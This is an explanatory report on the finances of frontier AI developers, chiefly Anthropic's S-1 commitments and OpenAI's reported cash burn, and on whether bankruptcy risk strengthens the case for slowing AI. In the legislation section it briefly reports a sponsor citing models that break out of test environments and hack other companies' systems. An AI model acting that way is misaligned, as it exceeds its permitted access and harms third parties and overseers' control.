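# Bankruptcy risk at frontier AI companies and the case for slowing AI development

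## The companies, the proposals to slow down, and how money could matter

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI (part of SpaceX since February 2026). Their models run on specialized chips housed in data centers, which the industry calls compute. Some developers have signed contracts to buy far more compute than their current sales could pay for, expecting sales to catch up. If sales don't, a developer could go bankrupt and leave its lenders, suppliers and shareholders with the losses.

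Some researchers, legislators and AI companies want AI development to slow down, or at least want the means to slow it. Most of them argue from safety, saying that advanced systems could cause severe harm before anyone can control them reliably. A separate, financial argument is that development should slow because the developers' finances put investors or the economy at risk, or make companies less careful. Both arguments could be right, but evidence for one is mostly not evidence for the other, because a company may build dangerous products whether or not it is financially sound.

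### Who depends on outside money

Google and Meta can pay for AI out of their large advertising profits. OpenAI and Anthropic have no other business to fund it. OpenAI had costs of $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13.07 billion, according to accounts published by the journalist Ed Zitron and summarized in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Investors and lenders have to cover the difference.

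Anthropic's dependence on new funding is harder to judge. The company filed a prospectus in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that it had $131 billion on hand out of $141 billion raised, and that more cash came in than went out in the first half of the year. So Anthropic did not need one funding round after another to keep operating. Its dependence lies in the future, because of compute contracts that Mowshowitz puts at roughly $800 billion, about six times the cash it held.

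Lenders make the same distinction between the two groups. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) explains that Google and the chip company Broadcom have long track records and several sources of cash, while Anthropic has very fast growth and a short history. Lenders therefore know less about how Anthropic would cope with a change in technology, competition or regulation. The two groups are also financially linked, so trouble at a developer without other income could spread to companies that have plenty of it. Google and Broadcom have promised to absorb part of the lenders' losses if the payments behind some of Anthropic's chips and data centers stop, and SpaceX, xAI's parent, rents compute to Anthropic.

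### Buying compute before the customers arrive

A developer has to commit to compute before it knows how much its customers will buy. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in early 2026 that it takes "a year or two" to build and reserve a data center. The company therefore has to forecast its sales that far ahead. Amodei also worked through what would happen if the forecast were wrong.

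Anthropic began 2026 with revenue running at about $10 billion a year, after growing roughly tenfold annually. If that pace held, revenue would run at $100 billion a year by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Anthropic could in theory order $1 trillion a year of compute to start then. But if revenue grew only fivefold a year, it would reach $250 billion, a quarter of the compute bill. If tenfold growth came a year late, revenue would be $100 billion, a tenth of the bill. Amodei said that even $800 billion in revenue would not save the company, because no hedge could cover the shortfall. He chose to order hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of compute and accept that Anthropic might have too little if demand boomed. He also said he had the impression that some rivals had not "written down the spreadsheet", but he is a competitor and gave no evidence.

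Amodei's other example, with made-up round numbers, shows why profit depends so heavily on forecasting demand. A developer pays $100 billion a year for compute. It uses half to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, and half to train new models, so it makes a profit of $50 billion. If customers want only half as much as expected, revenue falls to $75 billion while the compute bill stays the same, and the developer loses $25 billion. Three quarters of the chips are then free for research. In the short run, weak sales therefore leave a developer with more compute for training new models, provided that somebody covers the loss.

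The bill is rigid because of compute commitments, which are contracts to buy or lease compute in future years. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic had committed to at least $475 billion of cloud purchases and owed much of it even if its customers used little. Most customers pay by usage, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has been offering discounts to business customers who sign multi-year deals with minimum payments, which would narrow the mismatch between its fixed costs and its variable revenue.

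Some commitments are less binding. Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX's prospectus, which says Anthropic will pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, but that either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice. The payments would total about $45 billion over three years, but if Anthropic gave notice, it would owe only about $4 billion more. A headline total for a company's commitments can include both kinds of contract, in which case it overstates what the company would owe if it tried to get out.

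### The vocabulary of failure

Developers often quote annualized revenue, which scales recent sales up to a full year. A month with $2 billion of sales becomes $24 billion. The figure is informal and unaudited, and for a fast-growing company it is well above the revenue earned so far. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at more than $47 billion in May 2026. Kahn reported that the company's actual revenue for the first half of that year was $16.28 billion. Both figures can be correct because only the second is a total of sales already made.

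Cash burn is the cash a company spends in a period beyond what its business brings in. The funding gap is the money it must raise from outside to meet its planned payments. If a developer takes in $20 billion from customers in a year and pays out $50 billion, it burns $30 billion. If it has $10 billion in the bank that it is willing to spend, its funding gap is $20 billion. A large gap is not a sign of failure while investors are willing to fill it. In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion, Anthropic announced $50 billion of data-center investment, and Epoch AI has since traced nearly that much debt raised for the project. A developer gets into trouble if investors become unwilling to fund it while it still has a gap.

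A company can be insolvent in two ways. It may be unable to pay its debts as they fall due, or it may owe more than its assets are worth, even if it can pay this month's bills. For example, a company with $100 billion of data centers and $60 billion of debt owns more than it owes. But it is still insolvent in the first sense if $5 billion falls due on Friday, it has $1 billion in the bank, and nobody will lend against the data centers by then.

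Accounting losses are a poor guide to either condition. Anthropic's prospectus showed a loss of around $80 billion and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the first half of 2026. Mowshowitz traces the loss to a rise in the company's value. Anthropic had issued notes, a form of debt, that rose in value with its stock, and it had to book the increase as a loss even though it paid out no cash.

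The difference between the two conditions affects who might rescue the company. A company that is short of cash but worth more than it owes can usually offer a new investor something. When debts exceed assets, much of any new money goes to repaying existing lenders, so investors have good reason to stay away. Bankruptcy is the legal process that may follow in either case. It can end with the company still operating under new owners or with a sale of its parts, and the models and chips still exist in both outcomes.

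### The safety argument

Anthropic has itself published a version of the argument for slowing down that does not depend on developers' finances. In *When AI builds itself*, written for the company's Anthropic Institute in June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report that the length of task models can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, and that Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May. If this continues, AI systems may come to design and train their own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. People would then be overseeing work they no longer do and may not be able to follow. Today's models occasionally behave in ways their makers did not intend, and such faults could compound from one generation to the next until people lose control. Methods for checking and steering the systems may not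 be ready in time, and a slower pace would give researchers and governments a chance to catch up. But Favaro and Clark also expect AI to bring large benefits in science and healthcare, which a slowdown would presumably delay. They concede, too, that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it only lets the least cautious developers catch up.

### What slowing down would mean in practice

Favaro and Clark want the world to have the option to slow or pause frontier development, though they do not call for an immediate halt. They say Anthropic expects it would slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same in a way that outsiders could verify. Several well-funded companies in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and somebody would have to decide what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Verification is the hard part,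 since a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo and a developer that continued in secret could take the lead. One company could pause alone immediately, but they think that would mostly change which developer is ahead.

Public reaction to the paper immediately turned to money. Fortune (2026) described it as urging an industrywide pause just as a company worth almost $1 trillion prepared to go public. Outlook Business reported that Gary Marcus, an AI researcher at New York University, argued that Anthropic was appealing to investors ahead of its share sale and did not really want to pause. It also reported that Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, found the proposal less far-fetched than it would once have been. Marcus has a point, because the conditions are so demanding that Anthropic may never have to act on them. But they are also roughly the conditions a company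 would set if pausing alone really did achieve little, so they don't establish Anthropic's motive. The prospectus did not go further. Mowshowitz reads it as accepting outside evaluators inside the company but deferring the rest of an agenda called "Pacing the Frontier" until the whole industry takes part.

The proposals in Congress are more concrete. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released draft text of the SAFE AI Act on December 2, 2026, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the two with a third bill, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. None had become law by early December.

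The SAFE AI Act draft comes closest to a speed limit. It would allow CAISI, the government's center for testing AI, to make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development. The center could also require a given level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as letting it ban fully automated AI research. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost at once, but most of the other provisions would not take effect for 18 months. The center would not have to use its power to limit growth, so passing the law would not by itself slow any company down.

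The MONITOR Act would apply later, when a developer wants to release an advanced model. The developer would need approval first, with independent organizations doing the checking. That could delay a product for months while the developer continued training the next one. A delayed release would postpone sales, whereas a cap on inputs could leave the company paying for compute it is not allowed to use for training. The FRONTIER Act is the mildest of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. The strictest proposal comes from Senator Bernie Sanders, who has called for pausing advanced AI and banning superintelligence, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

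The sponsors justify their proposals on safety grounds. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs pointed to models that break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) mentioned the economy, but he meant the disruption that AI itself might cause.

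### Five ways money could matter

Bankruptcy risk could still bear on the case for slowing down, through at least five links:

1. The failure of a large developer could hurt the wider economy, through the lenders, suppliers and shareholders who have bet on it.
2. Financial pressure could make a company careless, for instance by tempting it to release a model before its staff have finished testing.
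3. A failed company could not pay for harm its models had caused.
4. Failure could itself slow AI, since research needs compute and somebody has to pay for it.
5. A deliberate slowdown could cause failure, by holding back the sales that the compute contracts assume.

These considerations do not all favor the same policy. Slowing AI to protect the economy could cause the bankruptcies it is meant to prevent. That risk is greater if a limit arrives after a company has signed its contracts, because its income falls while its payments continue. An earlier limit would keep its debts smaller. Someone worried about safety might fear the last year before a bankruptcy, when managers are desperate for revenue, but welcome the year after it. If failed companies cannot pay damages, the liability rules in the SAFE AI Act draft would be less effective than intended, but that seems a better argument for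 inspections or compulsory insurance than for slowing development.

Whether a company will fail and how its failure would affect safety are separate questions that need different evidence. Accounts, contracts and forecasts help in judging whether OpenAI or Anthropic could run out of money, but they are of very little use in predicting what would happen next. If OpenAI collapsed and Google hired its researchers and took over its data centers, AI development might slow only slightly. Favaro and Clark's paper includes an example of how much the financial and safety effects can differ. Of the futures it describes, the one in which AI progress stalls would give governments and societies the most time to adapt, though they think it unlikely. A developer that had ordered compute for a boom would also have the most trouble paying in that future.

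## What company accounts and filings show

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has another business to fund it. Only Anthropic has published its accounts, in its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document that an American company must file before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on October 26 and amended it on November 2 and November 10, and its shares began trading on November 19. OpenAI is still private, and most of what outsiders know about its finances in 2026 comes from unnamed people who talked to reporters.

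### What Anthropic earns from its compute

Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, about 80% of it from businesses that pay by usage. Kahn reported that serving customers cost $2.4 billion, or about 15 cents per dollar of sales, while computing and infrastructure for developing the next models cost $9.7 billion.

The $9.7 billion probably includes more than compute. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026), all of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion over those six months, and some of that presumably went to serving customers. The $9.7 billion may well be the whole research and development budget, including salaries.

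The difference matters because Kahn also reports that Anthropic makes more than two dollars of revenue for every dollar it spends on computing infrastructure. His half-year figures give lower ratios, about 1.3 if revenue is divided by the sum of the $2.4 billion and the $9.7 billion, and 1.8 if it is divided by $8.945 billion. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, traces the ratio to a measure Anthropic calls "compute efficiency", which is revenue divided by the cost of compute. The ratio above two covers only the second quarter, when Anthropic took in $11.6 billion and paid $5.6 billion for compute. Subtracting those amounts from the half-year totals gives a ratio of about 1.4 for the first quarter.

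Anthropic's ratio of revenue to compute spending has improved very quickly. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts the company's compute spending at $2.51 per dollar of revenue in early 2025 and 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026. But the ratio leaves out wages and every other cost, which is why a quarter in which revenue was more than twice compute spending produced an operating profit of only $974 million. It also covers only the compute that Anthropic already pays for. A company could have a good ratio in 2026 while signing contracts for far more capacity than it will ever need, so the ratio is weak evidence that the company can pay its bills in 2029.

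### A loss from ordering too little

The November 2 amendment added third-quarter results. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that Anthropic's revenue rose to $17 billion, but growth slowed to 47% from 144% the quarter before. The company returned to an operating loss, of $567 million.

Anthropic gave two main reasons for its $567 million operating loss in the third quarter. One was a $2.0 billion charge for a program that matches employees' charitable donations. The charge involved no cash, and without it the quarter would have shown a profit. The other was $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company as saying that this "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts. Price cuts and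 discounts also reduced revenue growth by about $600 million.

Anthropic lost money that quarter partly because it had reserved too little compute in advance and had to rent the rest at short notice. This forecasting error reduced its profit margin, which is much less serious than the error in Amodei's example, where ordering too much compute destroys the company. Still, expensive short-term rentals make another long contract look sensible, and Nolan suggests that this may help explain why Anthropic has signed so many.

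The third-quarter net loss was much larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of it came from the same non-cash charge on convertible notes as the first-half loss. Parekh attributes $72.4 billion of the $80.7 billion first-half loss to that charge.

Anthropic spent only $482 million of its operating cash flow on buildings and equipment in the first half, which left about $3.45 billion. Investors and other financing brought in far more over the same months, $110.8 billion. Parekh puts the company's cash and short-term investments at $131.7 billion at the end of June, while Tully puts them at $122 billion. Anthropic had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, but that figure includes a credit line, so the increase of about $15 billion over Parekh's June figure doesn't measure what the company earned over the summer.

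The low spending on equipment won't last either. Cloud companies have so far bought most of the chips and rented them out. Tully reports that Anthropic now plans in some cases to buy the chips itself and equip data centers that others operate. Such equipment makes up around 80% of a data center's cost, according to Tully.

### The bill for future compute

Press reports of Anthropic's commitments range from $475 billion to $901 billion. The company signed more contracts during the autumn, but most of the difference comes from what each report counts. The highest total is from the November 10 amendment, covered in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

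| Total | What it counts | Version of the filing | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least $475 billion | Cloud purchases | October 26 | Kahn |
| $630 billion | Seven contracts for cloud services and leased equipment | October 26 | Tully |
| Up to $750 billion | Cloud purchases plus chip leases | October 26 | Kahn |
| $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases, including some signed after September | November 2 | Rijo |
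| $900.9 billion | Purchase and lease obligations, updated | November 10 | EconoTimes |

None of these totals is quite the amount Anthropic would owe if demand collapsed. Tully found that 70% of the $630 billion, or about $441 billion, is non-cancellable, so Anthropic might avoid paying some of the rest. But according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), Anthropic expects another $150 billion to $175 billion of compute payments that it did not include in the $895.4 billion.

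The timing of the payments matters more than their total. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 30, 2026. It expects $451.6 billion of the commitments to fall due before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. If the first figure is part of the second, payments would average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. A year of sales at the third-quarter pace would bring in $68 billion. Before any other costs, that would cover almost all of the first year's commitments but little more than half of an average year's from then through 2030.

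Customers have promised very little of this money. At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion in remaining performance obligations, which are contracted sales it has yet to deliver and record. That is less than it sold in the second quarter alone. Anthropic told investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments and that it expects growth to slow.

Although contracted sales are low, existing customers have mostly increased their spending. Rijo reports net revenue retention of about 900% at the end of September, which means that customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much. More than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year, up from 950 a year before. These figures are good evidence that businesses find the product useful, but because they all come from a boom, they are poor evidence of what the same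 businesses would do in a recession, or if a rival offered something as good at half the price.

A rough estimate of Anthropic's exposure assumes that sales stay at their third-quarter level. Sales from October 2026 to the end of 2030 would then total about $288 billion, which is $163 billion less than the company's commitments for those years. Anthropic's cash, investments and credit line at the end of September, plus the proceeds of its share sale, come to about $264 billion. That would cover the shortfall and leave about $100 billion for everything else. Costs other than compute were about $8 billion in the first half of 2026, including some non-cash costs. At that rate, they would total nearly $70 billion over the same period.

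If its sales stayed flat, Anthropic could probably get through to 2030, though it would still have around $449 billion of commitments ahead of it. A lasting drop in sales of little more than 10% would use up its safety margin, as would the payments outside the official total if they fell due in the same years. This estimate assumes that Anthropic raises no new money and renegotiates nothing, which is too pessimistic for a mild slump but may be about right for a severe one.

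Amodei said at the DealBook Summit in December 2025 that Anthropic plans cautiously, around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which it should beat nine times out of ten. How safe this is depends on how well the company can estimate the 10th percentile, and a company whose sales grew about fourteenfold in a year has little history to base that estimate on. Even if the estimate is right, a one-in-ten chance of falling short is quite high for a company with $900 billion of commitments.

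### How much of the share sale went to Anthropic

Almost all of the money from Anthropic's public offering went to the company. The $81 billion figure in many news reports is for the base offering of 980 million shares at $83 each. When it set the price, Anthropic (2026) announced that it was selling about 956 million of those shares and existing shareholders were selling the rest. The banks running the sale then used their option to buy another 147 million shares from the company. That raised the public offering to $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to Anthropic. In its closing announcement, Anthropic (2026) also reported a private sale of $26 billion in shares to seven chip and cloud companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft.

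Existing shareholders therefore received about $2 billion of the $119.5 billion total. Anthropic estimates that it keeps about $117 billion after fees and expenses (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Some of this replaced financing that the company had already been promised. Google paid $10 billion for shares and reduced the financing it had agreed to provide by the same amount, and the chip company AMD did the same with $2.5 billion. Anthropic benefited from getting this money early and without conditions, but the sale increased its total funding by closer to $105 billion than $117 billion.

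The $117 billion would cover more than a year and a half of commitments at the first year's rate, but only 13% of the full $900.9 billion. The offering therefore makes failure in 2027 much less likely but does little to reduce the risk in the 2030s.

### OpenAI in press reports

OpenAI has no comparable filing, and every figure for 2026 in this part comes from the press. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) collects the main ones. Anonymous sources told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI's annualized revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's internal expectations. The Information reported that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round.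 A person familiar with OpenAI's finances told Fortune that the company had $130 billion on its balance sheet.

Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on foreign press reports, says that in September OpenAI sought to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It later cut the target to $20 billion and the valuation to $1.25 trillion, and had raised only about $11 billion by November 6. Over the year, it increased its cash burn forecast by $20 billion and its revenue forecast by only about $5 billion.

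OpenAI's spending rose well above plan just as its sales fell below it, which is more worrying than the late close of its funding round. A delayed round does not put a company that investors value at more than $1 trillion on the edge of insolvency. OpenAI disputes the pessimistic interpretation, and told Fortune that annualized revenue from business customers doubled in the third quarter and that advertising was growing quickly.

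Some of this depends on how OpenAI annualizes its revenue, and the company declined to explain its method to Fortune. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) describes the method as adding subscription income for a recent period to a yearly projection of usage. The advertising figures show how far an annualized number can be from a year's actual revenue. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said annualized advertising revenue had risen from $2 billion to $3 billion in under a month. According to Huxiu, the company got the second figure by projecting a full year of advertising sales from Cyber Monday, one of the biggest online shopping days of the year.

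Actual quarterly sales are harder to inflate. Huxiu puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at 1.7 times OpenAI's, which implies about $10 billion for OpenAI. Landymore reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter. If both figures cover the same three months, OpenAI spent about $2.35 for every dollar of revenue. Anthropic spent $1.03 per dollar of revenue in its loss-making quarter.

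### OpenAI's commitments and the trouble with runways

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X in November 2025 that the company was looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. CNBC reported in February 2026 that OpenAI was telling investors it aimed to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030.

Altman's figure was a total for deals over eight years, or $175 billion a year. The later figure was a spending target for a shorter period, and comes to $120 billion a year if it covers the five years from 2026 to 2030. On that basis the cut was about a third, compared with more than half based on the headline totals. A lower target also doesn't release OpenAI from contracts it has already signed. The largest in Huxiu's account is for about $300 billion of compute from the software and cloud company Oracle. OpenAI has not published a payment schedule like Anthropic's,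 so outsiders can't tell how much it owes each year or how much it could cancel.

Without a schedule, people often use a company's runway, which is the time until its money runs out at its current rate of spending. At $45 billion a year, OpenAI's $130 billion would last about 2.9 years, until late 2029.

This calculation assumes constant cash burn, but OpenAI burned only $3.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Huxiu. To reach $45 billion for the year, it would have to burn nearly $14 billion in each of the other three quarters. At that rate the money would last less than two and a half years. The calculation also leaves out payments that begin after 2026. If the Oracle contract ran evenly over five years, for instance, it would cost $60 billion a year, more than OpenAI's expected cash burn for 2026.

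OpenAI itself forecasts that it will burn $40 billion in 2027, a little less than in 2026. At that rate, its $130 billion would last more than three years. But the forecast assumes that revenue triples to $105 billion. If revenue were $50 billion instead and spending went ahead as planned, OpenAI would burn $95 billion that year, and the $130 billion would last about 16 months. That scenario is probably too harsh, because lower sales would reduce the cost of serving customers, and managers would surely cut some spending. Even so, one disappointing year of sales could halve the time the same cash would last.

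The starting figure is uncertain too. "On its balance sheet" may mean cash, cash and investments, or something looser. A developer would also get into difficulty before it ran out of money, because suppliers and lenders would demand stricter terms once they saw the balance falling. Anthropic is the clearest example of why calculating runway this way is unreliable. Its operations and investments together produced cash in the first half of 2026, so the calculation gives it an infinite runway, even though it had committed to paying out several times what it had.

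### SpaceX and Google

SpaceX's AI unit and Google, by contrast, can each draw on a parent company's other income. Both also earn money from the developers they compete with. SpaceX trains its own Grok models in its data centers and rents part of the capacity to Anthropic. The 90-day notice clause that Willison highlighted protects Anthropic if demand falls, but SpaceX could lose the rent after it has already paid for the buildings and chips.

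Google's ties to Anthropic are even larger. Anthropic has committed about $121 billion to Google's cloud business, and Google owned 13.4% of Anthropic after the share sale. Google could pay $10 billion for new shares in a single day and still offer another $10 billion in financing. If Anthropic failed, Google would lose money as a supplier and as a shareholder, but its advertising business would keep funding its own models. A shortage of outside funding would therefore hurt OpenAI and Anthropic first and leave Google with a larger share of frontier development.

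### How far to trust the numbers

Anthropic's filing is better evidence than anything available on OpenAI in 2026, but some of its figures are more reliable than others. Auditors check the annual accounts in a prospectus, but the statements for the first nine months of 2026, which contain nearly all of Anthropic's dramatic growth, are unaudited. The government did not vouch for them either, and Anthropic had to print a notice on the cover saying that the Securities and Exchange Commission had not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document. Investors can sue a company that misleads them in a prospectus, which is a better reason to trust the numbers than the commission's involvement.

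Leaked figures carry no such penalty, and the people who supply them may have an interest in the result. Gloomy reports help an investor who wants to buy into OpenAI at a low price, while cheerful ones help current shareholders. Similar numbers in several newspapers are weak confirmation, because they may all come from the same internal forecast. Leaks can still be reliable. OpenAI's 2025 accounts were leaked, but they had been audited, and the Financial Times verified them. According to Cape Fear Advisors, they showed an operating loss of $20.92 billion, a net loss of $60.4 billion, and close to half of all costs going to one supplier, Microsoft. These accounts are the most solid evidence on OpenAI, but they are a year old, and sales in this industry can grow tenfold in a year.

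Even perfect accounts would leave the main question open. They can establish what a company has promised to pay and how much cash it holds, but readers have to judge whether customers will keep buying and whether Google and Amazon would rather renegotiate than see a large tenant fail. Anthropic devoted 94 of the S-1's 335 pages to risks, by Parekh's count, but companies list risks mostly as a legal precaution, and the list is little help in estimating how likely each one is. For OpenAI, the most useful missing document is a basic list of commitments by the year they fall due. OpenAI would have to publish one when it goes public, which it plans to do in 2027.

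## Analysts' forecasts of the funding gap

OpenAI has not published its compute payments year by year, so analysts have to estimate them. To forecast the funding gap, they usually start by guessing how many people will use ChatGPT each year, what share will pay and how much, then add sales to businesses and advertising. They subtract this revenue from OpenAI's costs, including salaries and the compute it has contracted for, to get each year's cash burn. The funding gap is the total burn over the period minus the money OpenAI already has or can count on, such as cash, unused credit and promised investments.

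### HSBC's model of OpenAI

In November 2025, the bank HSBC published a widely reported forecast of OpenAI's funding gap. OpenAI had recently signed cloud deals worth $250 billion with Microsoft and $38 billion with Amazon, without raising new capital to pay for them. *OpenAI won't make money by 2030* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that HSBC expected OpenAI to spend $792 billion on cloud and AI infrastructure between late 2025 and 2030. HSBC forecast a funding gap of $207 billion even though it expected OpenAI's revenue to exceed $213 billion in 2030.

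HSBC forecast higher 2030 revenue for OpenAI than OpenAI's own forecast, which Gizmodo puts at about $200 billion. OpenAI had about 800 million users at the time, 5% of whom paid. Techzine reports that HSBC expected about three billion users by 2030, with 10% paying, which would raise the number of paying users from about 40 million to 300 million. HSBC also assumed that AI companies would win about 2% of the digital advertising market.

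Fudzilla gives most of the remaining numbers. HSBC put OpenAI's cumulative free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, at $282 billion by 2030. This must be a deficit, since Lichtenberg reports a negative total. HSBC offset it with $26 billion from Nvidia's promised investment and the sale of AMD shares, $24 billion of undrawn debt and equity facilities, and $17.5 billion of liquid funds. Subtracting these leaves $214.5 billion, which doesn't match the gap HSBC reported, so the press summaries probably omit or round something.

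The gap is the difference between two much larger amounts, so it is very sensitive to errors in either one. If OpenAI spends $792 billion on infrastructure and burns $282 billion overall, its revenue minus all its other costs must be about $510 billion. If that amount were 10% higher or lower, the gap would shrink or grow by $51 billion, or a quarter. A 40% difference would be enough to close the gap or double it.

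HSBC named several ways to close the gap. If 20% of users paid instead of 10%, OpenAI would take in another $194 billion by 2030, nearly the whole shortfall, though serving those customers would use up some of the money. Another 500 million users would add only $36 billion. OpenAI could also sell more advertising or use its chips more efficiently. HSBC thought borrowing would be harder, because Oracle and Meta had just borrowed heavily for AI and investors were getting nervous. Even in optimistic cases, the bank expected OpenAI to need new capital after 2030.

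### The forecast a year later

HSBC seems to have been too pessimistic about the share of users who pay. On December 2, 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying users, according to Huxiu. The data company PitchBook (2026) put weekly users at roughly 900 million in July. These figures suggest that about 11% of users pay, a little more than HSBC expected for 2030. But HSBC's revenue figure depends on the total number of users more than tripling, and that number has grown only slightly since the forecast.

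OpenAI's revenue is ahead of HSBC's projected path for now. Growing from $13.07 billion in 2025 to $213 billion in 2030 requires an average increase of about 75% a year. OpenAI's forecast that revenue will triple to $105 billion in 2027 implies about $35 billion for 2026, or 2.7 times the 2025 figure. Revenue would then need to grow about 57% a year for four more years to reach $213 billion.

The recent trend is much worse. OpenAI's revenue rose nearly 50% in the third quarter of 2026, and in October the press reported that the company expected annualized revenue of $70 billion or more by the end of the year. At the end of November it was still about $50 billion, almost 30% short with a month to go. Huxiu attributes the earlier optimism to the popularity of GPT-6, released in September, and the later disappointment partly to the cool reception of GPT-6.2. Since OpenAI's forecast for the next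 few months was so far off, exact figures for 2030 deserve little weight.

HSBC's $792 billion cost estimate has held up better than seemed likely in February 2026, when OpenAI's compute target was $600 billion. By July, the company had raised the target to about $750 billion, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI丨OpenAI算力開支目標飆升至7500億美元* (2026), a Hong Kong report based on the Wall Street Journal.

Investors filled a large part of the gap. On March 31, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had raised $122 billion (cited in an April 2026 note by Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook). That is 59% of the $207 billion gap that HSBC forecast, although HSBC may already have counted some of the money, such as Nvidia's contribution. *OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that by the autumn OpenAI was struggling to raise $30 billion. Knowing the size of the gap would not have helped anyone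 predict either the $122 billion raise or the later difficulty.

### Amodei's bankruptcy arithmetic

In February 2026, Dario Amodei gave an example in which Anthropic orders $1 trillion of compute a year. The example is a simple funding-gap forecast based on starting revenue, annual growth and the compute bill. Because growth compounds over the two years it takes to get a data center, revenue that starts at $10 billion reaches $1 trillion if it grows tenfold a year, but only $250 billion if it grows fivefold. Amodei said Anthropic would still go bankrupt with revenue of $800 billion, which corresponds to about ninefold growth a year.

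In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei also told Patel that the order would really be for $5 trillion, because the contracts would require Anthropic to pay $1 trillion a year for five years.

His example doesn't cover sales after 2027. If they stop growing, the shortfall recurs every year, but if they keep growing at the same pace, they catch up with the bill, and Anthropic only has to survive until then. The table shows both cases, counting only compute costs.

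| Growth in 2026 and 2027 | Annualized revenue at the end of 2027 | Shortfall per year if sales then stay flat | Total shortfall if the same growth continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | $1 trillion | None | None |
| About ninefold a year | $800 billion | $200 billion | About $11 billion, over five weeks |
| Fivefold a year | $250 billion | $750 billion | About $395 billion, over ten months |
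| Tenfold, but a year late | $100 billion | $900 billion | About $610 billion, over a year |

Amodei was therefore too certain about the $800 billion case. A company still growing ninefold a year would be only about $11 billion short, which investors would surely lend it. It would fail only if growth slowed sharply just as payment came due. He was probably right about the other two cases, because even if growth continued, Anthropic would need $395 billion or more within a year, over three times what it raised in the largest public offering on record.

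Dario Amodei worried mostly about timing, because a company could be right about the technology and still go bankrupt if revenue came too late. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) quotes him as confident that extremely capable AI was one to two years away, but less sure when large revenue would follow. He thought the lag could be a year or two and could even "stretch it to five years", though he doubted it would be that long.

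Anthropic has since committed to pay $900.9 billion, less than a fifth of the $5 trillion in the example. The annual payments matter more than the total. In the example, they are 100 times the revenue Anthropic had when it placed the order. Its actual payments average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030, or 1.7 times annual sales at the third-quarter 2026 pace. If sales grew by only 50% a year, they would reach $117 billion a year around the end of 2027.

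That is a much safer position, but Anthropic has become less cautious since Amodei spoke. In April 2026 Rolfes estimated that its infrastructure obligations were about one-twelfth of OpenAI's, which he put at $1.15 trillion. By November Anthropic's commitments had reached nearly 80% of OpenAI's April total. Differences in what people count can explain only a small part of the increase. Anthropic's revenue growth has also slowed, to 47% in the third quarter. If that quarterly rate continued, revenue would multiply by 4.7 in a year, slightly below the fivefold growth that bankrupts the company in Amodei's example.

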